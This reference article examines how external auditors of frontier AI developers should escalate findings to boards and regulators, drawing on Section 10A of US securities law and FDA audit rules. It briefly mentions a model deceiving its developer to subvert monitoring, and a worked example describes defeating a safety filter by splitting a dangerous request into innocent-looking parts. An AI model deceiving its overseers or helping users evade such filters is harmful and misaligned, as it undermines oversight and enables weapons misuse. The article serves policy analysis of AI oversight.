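# Reporting Duties of External Auditors of Frontier AI Developers to Boards and Regulators

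## Who audits frontier AI developers, and why it matters whom they tell

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The major developers have written rules to keep their models from contributing to a catastrophe, and outside organisations have begun to check whether the developers follow those rules. An external auditor is an outside organisation engaged to judge a developer's conduct or controls against stated criteria and report a conclusion. The auditor's reporting duties determine whether the developer's managers, its board of directors, a government regulator or the public learn of a serious finding, and how soon. Until recently, who was told depended almost entirely on a private contract between the auditor and the developer.

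### Developers and their frameworks

Definitions of the frontier differ. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition based on capability, which includes general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. Legislators have preferred a number that a company can look up. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large" frontier developer, and most of the law's obligations apply to it. A compute threshold is easy to administer but quickly becomes outdated. Developers now also gain performance from the computing power a model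 uses while it answers (Brundage and colleagues, 2026), and a training threshold does not count that computing power.

A frontier AI framework is a developer's written rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from its models. SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to publish one and comply with it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The framework must describe, among other things, the company's capability thresholds, its review before a release,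 its protection of model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) and its use of third parties to assess risk.

The important words for an auditor are "comply with". They make a company's own promises a legal standard, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models and tracks the laws on them. But the company decides what to promise, so an auditor can find full compliance with a weak framework. Brundage and colleagues find few substantive standards in existing regulation, and note that company frameworks often set the level of unacceptable risk very high and make vague claims about safeguards.

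### Audit, evaluation, internal audit and inspection

Suppose a company promises in a framework to test each new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and to hold back any model that scores above a threshold. An evaluator is an outside body that runs such a test, or tests the safeguards around the model, and reports the results. An auditor checks whether the company ran the promised test and whether the people who approved the release acted on the score. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to assure others that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. An audit may include evaluations, which on their own need not lead to any verdict on the company.

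The same paper recommends that auditors examine the company as a whole. An audit of one public product could find no problems yet miss an internal research model with broader permissions, or model weights in poorly secured storage. A company-wide audit also involves reading decision records and interviewing staff, which makes the auditor much more likely to end up with findings about the people who run the company.

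A company's own staff carry out internal audits. They may have some independence from the people who build the products, but Brundage and colleagues do not think they can provide credible assurance on their own.

In a government inspection, a public authority uses its own staff and legal powers to examine the company, so the state knows about a finding as soon as an official makes it. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, already test models before release, but they are evaluators rather than inspectors because developers take part voluntarily.

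Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public supervision. They argue that governments have trouble hiring and keeping enough specialists, and that a largely private system avoids concentrating power over AI oversight in a single institution. A drawback of this arrangement is that a private auditor's findings reach the government only if someone sends them.

### Who hires the auditor, and what the contract settles

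The developer normally decides whether to have an outside assessment, picks the assessor and negotiates the terms. Legislators have begun to make outside assessments mandatory. METR reports that Illinois has enacted SB 315, which requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The FRONTIER Act, a bill pending in Congress, would require the largest developers to retain a government-licensed assessor. Six technology companies have signed a voluntary accord with the White House that provides for outside auditors.

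An engagement contract sets the scope of the work and each side's responsibilities. It should also settle what the auditor may examine, how it may use and store what it learns, when the developer may widen or withdraw access, and what happens after a leak. The contract also covers publication rights, which matter most for reporting. Brundage and colleagues write that each developer and evaluator currently negotiate these terms privately under strict confidentiality, and some developers do not name the evaluators they have used. There are signs of standardisation, however. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements for testing before release, and the AI Evaluator Forum, which evaluators formed in December 2025, has issued its first standard, AEF-1, which requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest.

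The most obvious conflict of interest is that an auditor paid by the company it examines has a reason to keep that company content, and the resulting bias need not be conscious. Brundage and colleagues point to the "rubber stamping" in finance before the 2008 crisis, and cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Banning fees that depend on the audit's result removes only the crudest incentive, because the auditor can still expect a friendly report to bring in next year's contract. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. Frontier AI has so few developers that a specialist auditor would struggle to stay under such a limit.

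Even a non-profit evaluator that runs on donations and takes no fee can feel the same pressure to soften a conclusion, because it needs access to the next model and the developer grants that access at its own discretion. The proposed remedies mostly change who pays, with the money coming from insurers, a fund that a regulator administers, or a levy on the industry. Brundage and colleagues want progress on such alternatives by the end of 2026 but recommend none of them yet because the evidence is thin. One of the few exceptions they cite is an experiment on third-party auditors of polluting firms in India, which Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013.

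The usual order of an audit adds to the difficulty, because the people best placed to suppress a finding are often the first to receive it. The auditor shows its draft to the company so that the company can correct factual errors, supply evidence the auditor missed, and fix faults before anyone publishes them. Under Brundage and colleagues' scheme, the full report then goes to the board and the relevant executives, and "in some cases" to regulators, though the scheme does not specify which cases. The public may get a summary that the company publishes and the auditor attests is fair. If the auditor finds that an executive approved a release in breach of the framework, that executive or a close colleague may be among the first to read the finding. The same person may be able to dispute it, mark the details as confidential, delay the board's copy, or look for a different auditor next year.

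The risk arises when auditors report only to management. That does not mean they should routinely bypass managers, since only the developer can fix the fault and an auditor with partial access will sometimes be wrong.

### Why incident reporting by developers does not fill the gap

California already requires developers to report certain incidents to the government, and New York will do the same from 2027. These rules apply only to developers, not to their auditors, and they don't cover audit findings.

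California Legislature drew the category narrowly. Under SB 53 a "critical safety incident" is any of these events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

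The developer must report the incident to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be a law enforcement agency. Under New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, a developer will have only 72 hours to report to the state's Department of Financial Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to METR's comparison of the laws. Citizens cannot obtain California's incident reports through records requests, as CalMatters (2025) explained shortly before the law took effect, and even the copies sent to the governor and state legislators may be redacted.

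An auditor's duty to report, where one exists, depends on what the auditor finds, whether or not anyone has been harmed. The auditor might find that the company skipped a test its framework promised, or that far too many employees can copy the weights of its best model. Neither is a critical safety incident, and even theft of the weights falls outside the clause on weights until someone is hurt. A developer can therefore comply with every incident rule while its auditor has a serious finding that no authority knows about.

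Under California's SB 53, a developer's 15 days to report an incident run from when it discovers the incident, so an auditor who tells a manager about an unreported one has arguably triggered the deadline. SB 53 also forbids a large developer to make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its own framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that had read its auditor's contrary finding would struggle to use that defence. Both provisions put pressure on the developer, but neither requires the auditor to report anything. Members of the public may report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, so an auditor could possibly report there, but only events that meet the definition. California and New York do not require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing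 by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

### The present field and its assurance levels

Few organisations do this work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that dedicated safety evaluation of frontier AI employed only a few hundred people full-time at the start of 2026. METR had 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which looks mainly for deceptive behaviour in models, had 15 to 20. SecureBio assesses biological risks, Irregular has tested cyber capabilities, and Transluce concentrates on evaluations that examine a model's internals. The UK AI Security Institute was much larger, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. Conventional security auditing is more mature, and some leading developers buy it, but it was not designed for hazards such as the theft of model weights.

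Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. An auditor at the lowest level relies heavily on what the company tells it, while one at the highest assumes that the company may be trying to deceive it.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
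| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to one system, some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Achievable; early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial view of the system's internals, decision records, staff interviews | Faults in areas it did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
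| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, authority to examine any decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, or collusion | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 |

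The authors recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They call their cost figures loose and very uncertain, and their dates for the upper levels assume large investments begin soon. Several of them work for evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have first-hand knowledge of current practice and a stake in the demand for audits.

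The paper reports that practice had barely reached AAL-1, the bottom of its scale, and that auditing in its full sense did not yet exist. It counts among the first examples of AAL-1 METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by the company's models. METR examined Anthropic's methods and evidence, including evaluation results and descriptions of safeguards. In one analysis, METR also used the unredacted version of a safety document, so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. Most evaluators had much less access. They queried the model as an ordinary customer would, or had a short window before release, rarely more than a few weeks and often only days. They tested models and seldom looked at management, and the paper reports no known outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture. An evaluator with such limited access may well discover a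 dangerous capability, but is unlikely to discover that an executive overrode the company's safety framework, because it never sees the records that would show this.

The levels also differ in who sees the audit report and who may pay the auditor. Brundage and colleagues give an oversight body the unredacted report and the ability to inspect the audit itself as a standard feature only at AAL-3, which is also the only level where someone other than the developer must pay the auditor. At the two lower levels, the only ones they considered achievable in 2026, the developer may pay, and whether a regulator sees the full report depends on the case.

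## How financial auditors escalate illegal acts, and how often they do

Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act determines when an auditor's serious finding about an American public company must reach the government. Congress enacted it in December 1995 as part of the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, which otherwise made it harder for defrauded investors to sue companies and their accountants. It applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 1 January 1996. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has received roughly five reports a year under the section. Accountants and their critics have disagreed since the reports were first counted about whether so low a number is good news.

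### The steps of Section 10A

The U.S. Code requires every audit of a public company's financial statements to include procedures that give reasonable assurance of detecting illegal acts with a direct and material effect on the figures. It defines an illegal act as any act or omission that violates a law, or a rule with the force of law, so the term covers far more than accounting fraud.

Auditors must respond to a wider range of illegal acts than they must look for. The duty to respond begins when an auditor detects "or otherwise becomes aware of" information that an illegal act has or may have occurred, whether or not the act seems to affect the accounts. A tip from an employee could be enough. The auditor must then decide whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred and, if so, work out its possible effect on the accounts, including fines, penalties and damages the company might have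 to pay.

The auditor must tell the appropriate level of management about the illegal act as soon as practicable. It must also make sure that the audit committee, a group of independent directors who hire and oversee the auditor, is adequately informed, or the whole board if there is no such committee. Telling a manager and relying on him to inform them does not satisfy the statute. These duties apply unless the act is clearly inconsequential.

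Most matters should end there. The auditor owes the full board a formal report only if, once the committee knows, it reaches all three of these conclusions:

- the illegal act has a material effect on the financial statements;
- senior management has not taken timely and appropriate remedial action, and the board has not made it do so;
- the auditor can reasonably expect this failure to justify a departure from its standard audit report, or its resignation.

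Auditors therefore do not report an illegal act that management corrects promptly, however large its effect on the accounts, or one that has only a small effect, even if management refuses to correct it.

If the board receives the report on a Monday, the company must notify the SEC by the end of Tuesday and give the auditor a copy of the notice. If the auditor has no copy by then, it must either resign or send the SEC its own report by the end of Wednesday. The missing copy is enough to trigger this duty, so the auditor does not have to find out what the company told the SEC.

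An auditor can choose whether to keep the client, but even if it resigns, it must send the SEC its report within one business day of the company's failure to give notice. This requirement appears in the statute immediately after the paragraph that lets the auditor choose between resigning and reporting. Some official summaries present resignation as a way to avoid reporting. The SEC's 2018 *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission*, for example, mentions the two options but not the resigning auditor's duty to report.

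That paragraph covers only a firm that resigns at the last step, after reporting to the board. An auditor that resigns before reaching a conclusion has no report to send, although separate rules require the company to disclose the auditor's departure. The statute also sets no fixed deadlines for the earlier stages. The only time limits are "as soon as practicable" for the auditor's investigation and "timely" for management's remedy, so the two-day sequence at the end can follow months of discussion.

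The SEC can fine an audit firm that wilfully breaks the rules on the final escalation steps, along with anyone else who caused the violation. The statute protects the auditor from private lawsuits over what it says in a report to the SEC.

### The record since 1996

Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO, formerly the General Accounting Office), has counted these reports on two occasions. GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2000) found six reports up to 14 December 1999. The SEC had also identified seven other cases in which an auditor might have been required to report. It concluded that four showed no illegal act of the kind that must be reported. The other three had become active enforcement cases.

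The second review, GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003), found 23 more reports between 15 December 1999 and 15 May 2003, bringing the total to 29. The pace rose from fewer than two a year to nearly seven in this period, which included the collapse of Enron. The reports concerned matters such as improperly recognised revenue, inadequate disclosures and concealed expenses for stock options.

SEC officials told GAO that they investigated every report. Of the 29 companies, ten were under active investigation in May 2003 and eight had already faced SEC action. The SEC had closed the other eleven cases without formal action, sometimes because the company had gone out of business or had very few assets, and sometimes because it had fixed the problem after talking to the SEC. Auditors filed few reports, but about six in ten had led to an enforcement action or an active investigation.

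GAO has not published a later count that anyone cites. Most figures since then come from the SEC's estimates of how much work its reporting rules create, which federal paperwork law requires. Its 2018 statement gives an average of about five reports a year over 22 years, or about 110 in all, some 80 of them after GAO stopped counting. The SEC's *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request; Reinstatement without Change* (2025) puts the number at fewer than ten a year. The SEC had let the rule's paperwork approval lapse in June 2021 because a requirement that produces so few reports does not legally count as a collection of information. Neither GAO nor the SEC separates notices that companies sent from reports that auditors sent after a company stayed silent, so nobody outside the SEC can tell how often auditors have had to report.

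Francine McKenna (2012) recounts her attempts to get auditors' reports of illegal acts from the SEC through freedom-of-information requests. The SEC said that a request going back to 2003 was too extensive, partly because it had never put into service the computer tracking system that its staff had described to GAO. She narrowed the request to January 2007 through September 2011, but the SEC withheld the reports, and even their number, as investigative records.

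The SEC has also pursued auditors who failed to escalate. It filed its first such actions on 31 October 2000, and FindLaw's *Greater Use of SEC Enforcement Tool Against Accounting Firms Has Important Consequences* lists a case involving the company Solucorp among the earliest. By May 2003 there were seven, according to GAO. That is a lot compared with the 29 reports. In five of the seven, the auditors accepted suspensions from practice before the SEC for one to ten years. In the sixth they paid penalties, and the seventh was still in court. DiBianco and Lawrence (2007), two lawyers who reviewed later cases, found that sanctions also included censure and repayment of audit fees. They read some of those cases as suggesting that a mere disagreement over how to apply an accounting standard could trigger the duty.

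Two SEC statements about the following years appear to conflict. McKenna also asked the SEC for all actions between 2007 and September 2011 against auditors who had failed to report likely illegal acts, and it replied that it could find no records of any. Yet in December 2011 the chief accountant of its enforcement division, Scheck (2011), said in *Remarks before the 2011 AICPA National Conference* that several cases filed in the past year had alleged violations of Section 10A. Both statements may be true, because an auditor can violate Section 10A without failing to report. In April 2011, for instance, the SEC sanctioned the Indian affiliates of PricewaterhouseCoopers over their audits of Satyam, a company with a large accounting fraud, under the part of Section 10A that requires procedures to detect illegal acts, not the part that requires a report. According to the SEC, the auditors had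 nothing to report because they had not done the work that would have uncovered the fraud.

### Why auditors file so few reports

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's own body, gave GAO the most reassuring explanation in 2000 and repeated it in 2003. It said managers or directors usually act in good time once the auditor tells them about an illegal act, so no report is required. The SEC's 2018 statement that the duty gives auditors extra leverage over management supports part of this explanation. An auditor can point out to a reluctant finance director that the SEC will otherwise learn of the act within two business days after the board does.

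That explanation is plausible, and SEC officials accepted it as one of several, but nobody has counted the cases that ended this way. GAO noted that the AICPA had not specifically studied the matter, and the AICPA's members had an obvious stake in the answer.

John Dingell, the congressman who had asked for GAO's review, did not believe it. In a letter released by the Committee on Energy and Commerce Democrats (2003), he called the numbers "abysmal" and asked where the missing reports were. He compared the 29 reports with the 150 accounting-related cases that the SEC had brought in the fourteen months from January 2001 to February 2002. The comparison weakens the idea that the duty stops misconduct early, because in those cases nobody had stopped the misconduct or quietly corrected it to the SEC's satisfaction. But it does not show that 150 auditors failed in their duty to report, because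 some may never have noticed anything, and in other cases the effect on the accounts may have been too small to require a report.

Auditors may also avoid reaching the conclusions that would oblige them to report. In 2000, SEC officials told GAO that the count might be low partly because auditors had decided that no report was due, which the AICPA disputed. The statute makes such avoidance easy because all three conditions are judgements that the auditor makes about its own client. The third depends on whether the auditor expects to qualify its opinion or resign, and it could lose the client by doing either. A firm unwilling to take that risk has a strong motive to decide that the condition does not apply.

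Scheck described a case that closely fits this account. The previous auditor had warned its successor that management's statements might be unreliable. Management supplied unsigned contracts as evidence and resisted adjustments to the accounts. An informant said that some sales might be fictitious, and the audit found signs that the informant was right. The auditor accepted management's explanations anyway. Scheck thought the process could fail in two ways well before any notice to the SEC was due. The company might investigate poorly, for example by relying on its own lawyers when the matter called for outsiders. The auditor might also mishandle the matter, for example if the audit team never told the experts at its own head office. He also complained of memos on materiality that went mechanically through a list of official examples and left out facts that both the company and the auditor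 knew.

Auditors do sometimes avoid concluding that an illegal act occurred, but it is much harder to tell how often, because an auditor that persuades itself against that conclusion leaves little trace unless the fraud comes to light some other way. Scheck suspected that most firms took the duty seriously.

The simplest explanation is that the conditions for reporting are narrow. In 1999, before GAO had published any count, the SEC expected that companies and auditors would rarely meet them, and its 2018 statement attributes the low estimate to the "high reporting threshold". Auditing standards reduce the number of reports further. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which writes the standards for audits of public companies, distinguishes violations that affect the accounts directly, such as breaches of tax or pension law, from those that affect them only indirectly, such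 as breaches of environmental or money-laundering rules. PCAOB (2023) acknowledges that an audit does not normally include procedures to detect indirect violations, even though the fines can be substantial. The board proposed to abolish the distinction. PCAOB's *Docket 051* (2023) lists that proposal and a public roundtable in March 2024, but no final rule.

Narrow reporting conditions are the best-supported explanation, because the legal text and the SEC's own forecasts both point to them, but they cannot explain every missing report. A large accounting fraud is material almost by definition, so if the SEC found one that no auditor had reported, the auditor either missed it or avoided reporting it, unless management was already correcting it. Early correction and avoidance look the same to the SEC because neither produces a report. Telling them apart would require a count of the matters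 auditors brought to audit committees and how each one ended. Financial regulators have never published such a count. An AI regulator could collect one from the start at little cost, because there are only a handful of frontier AI developers.

### What AI audits could borrow

Section 10A's most useful feature is its low threshold for reporting inside the company and high threshold for reporting to the government. An auditor that finds a possible violation must tell management and the audit committee before it knows whether the violation is serious. An auditor of an AI developer could do the same. If it found signs that the developer had skipped a test promised in its framework, it would immediately tell the responsible managers and a board committee, and debate the seriousness of the omission later. This would prevent an executive at fault from withholding the finding from the board.

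The final steps carry over to AI audits almost unchanged because they don't depend on accounting. The company gets the first chance to notify the regulator and must prove to the auditor that it has done so. If the auditor receives no proof, it reports to the regulator directly. The rule that an audit firm cannot avoid reporting by resigning also carries over, although an AI version would be better if it also covered auditors that leave before reaching a formal conclusion.

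The audit committee's role is harder to copy. Since 2002 this committee, not management, has been responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing a listed company's auditor, and its members may not take consulting fees from the company. Stock exchanges must refuse to list a company without such a committee. A private AI developer faces no such listing requirement, and the only people above management might be directors whom management chose. Reporting to the whole board, the statute's fallback, would be less useful there.

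### Where the analogy breaks down

Section 10A relies on broad agreement among accountants about what correct accounts look like. The third condition refers to a departure from the auditor's standard report, and a standard report is possible only because there are accepted accounting principles to measure accounts against. AI auditors have nothing comparable and mostly have to measure a developer against promises it wrote itself. Two competent auditors could disagree about whether the same weak safeguard violates the developer's framework.

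The concept of materiality may transfer to AI audits better than the rules around it. Scheck explained that the US Supreme Court treats a fact as material if a reasonable investor would probably see it as significantly changing the total mix of information. A workable test for a material deviation from a developer's framework is whether it would change a regulator's or a member of the public's judgement of the developer's compliance. Applying this test requires judgement, however, and Scheck's complaint about perfunctory memos shows how auditors and clients can weaken such a test even in a profession with detailed standards and a regulator that reads the files.

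A bigger difficulty is that many of the things an AI auditor should worry about are legal. A developer breaks no law when its new model turns out to be good at helping people make biological weapons, when its safety team is demoralised, or when it is careless about warnings. Laws such as California's SB 53 narrow the gap by making it illegal for a large developer to breach its own framework, but this doesn't cover dangers the framework never mentions. An AI auditor's reporting duty that copied the term "illegal act" from financial auditing would therefore miss some of the worst risks.

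Because Section 10A is concerned with the accounts, an illegal breach can put a great many people at risk without requiring a report to the SEC. If a listed developer violates SB 53 and its financial auditor happens to learn of it, the auditor must tell management and the audit committee. A report to the SEC would also require a material effect on the financial statements, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. For a company that only just qualifies as a large developer, with revenue of $500 million, that is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The auditor would have to count many violations, or foresee large damages, before the breach became material to investors.

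Financial errors also tend to be correctable. A company can restate its accounts, and some investors may get their money back. But if thieves copy a model's weights, the developer cannot retrieve every copy. Letting management and the board try a remedy first is reasonable when the likely result of waiting is a larger financial loss, but much harder to defend when the auditor finds an imminent catastrophic risk.

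Section 10A also applies only to registered accounting firms when they audit the financial statements of companies that have registered securities, must file reports with the SEC, or have filed to sell securities to the public. Google's parent, Alphabet, is a listed company, so its financial auditor is under the duty. Anthropic and OpenAI both grew on private investment. A private company's auditor comes under the duty once the company files a registration statement, even before the statement takes effect. An organisation such as METR that reviews a developer's safeguards is not auditing financial statements, so Section 10A gives it no duty to report to the SEC, whether or not the developer is listed.

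Suspension from practice before the SEC is a serious threat to an accountant because auditing public companies requires the regulator's permission. AI auditing is not yet a licensed profession, so officials have no licence to suspend. If legislators introduce one, they will face a trade-off, because so few organisations do this work that a ten-year ban on one could remove much of the available expertise.

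There are also too few frontier AI developers to expect many reports. Scheck spoke of thousands of public companies. If there are 5,000, five reports a year is one for every thousand companies, and at that rate ten AI developers would generate one report in a century. Developers under heavy commercial pressure, with immature controls, may well give their auditors cause to report more often. Still, an AI law that copied Section 10A's conditions word for word might never produce a report, and after ten years without one, nobody could tell whether the developers had behaved well or the auditors had ignored illegal acts.

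## Which findings should leave the audit team

An auditor with good access to a frontier AI developer will notice far more faults than anyone outside the audit team needs to hear about. Section 10A sorts a financial auditor's findings by whether the company broke the law, which suits AI badly because many of the dangers involve no illegal act. Food and medical-device regulators also rely on private auditors, and they require those auditors to report some findings to them based on the danger to the public.

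### How food and device auditors recognise a public danger

Under a US programme for imported food, accredited private certifiers audit foreign food facilities. In its proposed rules, *Accreditation of Third-Party Auditors/Certification Bodies to Conduct Food Safety Audits* (2013), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) argued that a duty to report dangers was necessary for public confidence in these certifiers. The final rule, 21 CFR 1.656, requires a certifier to notify the FDA immediately of any condition it finds that "could cause or contribute to" a serious danger to public health.

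The certifier does not have to find that the facility broke a rule or that anyone is likely to fall ill. The reporting rule makes no exception for a facility that promises to fix the problem, and it even covers consultative audits, which a facility orders for its own internal use. AI developers may soon order similar audits. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the state's mandatory audits begin in 2028. A reporting duty limited to mandatory audits would not cover a danger found in a trial audit.

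Less urgent problems reach the FDA in the ordinary audit report. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, the report must list deficiencies that could cause serious illness or death and those that may cause only temporary or reversible harm. For most deficiencies, a certifier can use any reliable method to check that the facility has corrected the problem, but the eCFR requires an on-site check for any danger that required immediate notification.

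The Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) lets one audit of a manufacturer serve the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. Its auditors grade each nonconformity, or unmet requirement, from 1 to 5. Under FDA's *Guidelines on the use of Quality management system* (2021), a failure starts at 3 if it concerns a part of the international quality standard that directly influences a device's safety or performance. It starts at 1 if it concerns a supporting part, such as the control of documents. The auditor then adds one point for each of these circumstances:

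- an earlier audit found the same kind of failure;
- the manufacturer neither documented a required procedure nor carried it out properly;
- the failure led to the release of devices that did not meet requirements.

The total can reach 6, but the grade is capped at 5. Regulators receive an early notice if an audit produces one grade 5 or more than two grade 4s, according to FDA's *Post-Audit Activities and Timeline Policy* (2022). Supporting failures score at most 4, so it takes at least three to trigger the notice, whereas a single direct failure can trigger it with two of the extra points.

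Two examples in the guidelines are useful for AI because the manufacturer breaks a rule it chose for itself. In the first, the manufacturer skips a yearly revalidation of a moulding process that its own procedure requires. The process has not changed and the quality standard does not require an annual check, so the failure starts at 1. In the second, the manufacturer skips the quarterly radiation-dose checks that show its products are sterile, and the failure starts at 3. An AI auditor could treat broken promises in a framework the same way, according to what each promise protects.

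MDSAP also requires auditors to send the early notice, whatever the scores, if they perceive a public health threat or detect fraud or counterfeit products. AI audits need such an override even more, because no accepted standard identifies which of a developer's procedures bear directly on catastrophic risk. An MDSAP grade also stays the same after the manufacturer corrects the fault, whereas under Section 10A the regulator usually doesn't learn of a fault that the company corrects promptly.

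### Compliance with a framework and adequacy of a framework

A compliance audit checks whether a developer followed its framework, while an adequacy assessment evaluates whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. The U.S. House of Representatives' pending *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require an annual compliance audit of every large developer. Only a very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months, would also have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a government-licensed assessor, to judge adequacy. Illinois will require a compliance audit in which, according to Levi and colleagues, the auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the state's law and whether its internal controls work.

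Suppose a framework allows a company to release a model with dangerous biological knowledge only if a filter blocks at least 95 per cent of a fixed set of 1,000 dangerous requests. The filter blocks 970, the responsible executive signs the approval, and the company releases the model. The auditor finds a note in the test records from an engineer who usually got past the filter by splitting a request into innocent-looking parts. The framework does not require a test for this, and nobody followed up the note.

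A compliance auditor checks the score and the signature and concludes that the developer followed its framework. The FRONTIER Act would require the auditor to describe material deviations, but there are none. The auditor's recommendations would only have to cover how the developer can comply better, so the auditor could leave the engineer's note out of the report. An adequacy assessor reading the same file would have to consider whether the filter stops people who are trying to get past it. The assessor would record a deficiency and recommend a fix.

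Suppose instead that the filter blocked only 940 requests and the executive approved the release anyway. The compliance auditor would have a material deviation to report, but this release may be hardly more dangerous than the first. The filter lets through 60 requests instead of 30, and in both cases a simple trick defeats it most of the time. Auditing compliance alone also rewards developers for adopting lenient frameworks, since these contain fewer commitments that they could break.

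The main objection to adequacy assessments is that they leave too much to the assessor's opinion. The FRONTIER Act defines mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest assessors could differ widely on both, and a developer could reasonably complain that its assessor was making policy. The bill partly addresses this by having the government approve each IVO's benchmarks and methods in advance.

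Australia has a middle course for investment funds. *Auditor obligations* (2025), a guide by the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, explains that the auditor of a fund's compliance plan must state whether the operator followed the plan and whether the plan still meets the legal requirements. An AI auditor could likewise check a framework against any minimum legal requirements without weighing benefits against risks. In the example, this would help only if the law required filters to withstand deliberate attempts to bypass them.

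A cheaper remedy is to keep the audit narrow but widen the duty to report. Under the food rules, certifiers check compliance with food-safety requirements but must also report any serious danger they discover. If an AI developer's compliance auditor had the same duty, it would not have to search for weak safeguards, but it could not ignore the engineer's note. It would still miss dangers that only someone assessing adequacy would look for, so the largest developers need both kinds of review.

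### Five grades of finding

The five grades below are this reference's own synthesis, and no law or auditing standard uses them. They rank findings by how widely the auditor should report them, which does not always match how much harm the findings could cause.

| Grade | Finding | Example | Who should hear of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor lapse | A routine retest of the filter is a week late, and neither the filter nor the model has changed | The responsible manager |
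| 2 | Material deviation from the framework | An executive releases the model although the filter failed the promised test | Senior management and a board committee; the regulator through the regular audit report |
| 3 | Inadequate safeguard, although the developer followed the framework | The filter passes its test, but splitting requests defeats it | Senior management, the full board and the regulator |
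| 4 | False or misleading statement by the developer | The developer announces that the filter is reliable and omits the known weakness | Directors who had no part in the statement, the regulator and anyone else who received it |
| 5 | Imminent catastrophic risk | Someone publishes the trick while the model is still available to the public | The developer and the authority that can order a halt, at the same time |

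Managers can correct minor lapses, and a board that received every one would soon stop reading them. Auditors may not even need to record some of them. FDA's *MDSAP Medical Device Regulatory Audit Reports* (2018) lets auditors omit a failure if the manufacturer has already recorded and investigated it, is correcting it on schedule, and will check that the correction worked. This gives companies a reason to record their own mistakes honestly. If a minor lapse recurs after the developer claims to have fixed it, the auditor should raise its grade.

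An AI auditor could judge whether a deviation is material using the factors that ASIC lists for a similar decision, including whether a breach is continuing, how senior the people involved are, whether anyone seems to have been dishonest, and who else might be harmed. The auditor should tell a board committee about a material deviation, because the executives who approved it should not be the only people to judge it. If the developer is already correcting the deviation, the auditor can normally wait until the regular report to tell the regulator.

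Auditors have to report an inadequate safeguard to the full board because fixing it requires changing the framework rather than following it more carefully. They should also tell the regulator, even though the developer has broken no promise, because other developers may rely on the same kind of safeguard and their auditors may not have noticed the weakness. Developers may object that this punishes them for doing what they said they would do. The regulator can address this objection by treating these reports as warnings and not penalizing developers that act on them.

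An auditor should not have to prove that anyone lied before reporting a false statement. The FRONTIER Act would require an IVO to report when it determines that certain earlier representations by the developer are "no longer accurate" or are materially misleading, so a claim that was true in March could become reportable in June because the model has changed. By contrast, the bill bans false statements in developers' transparency reports only when the developer makes them knowingly. A false statement casts doubt on everything else the auditor has accepted on the developer's word, which is a great deal at the lower assurance levels.

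The highest grade is the hardest to define. The FRONTIER Act describes an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", but a risk can be present for years before anyone is harmed. Nearly every catastrophic risk is therefore imminent if the definition is read literally, and a narrower reading would make the auditor wait for signs that an attack is near. An IVO would have to refer a case for an emergency order only if the model fails to achieve acceptable mitigation, which depends on how its benefits compare with its risks. An IVO that believed strongly in a model's benefits could conclude that it had nothing to refer.

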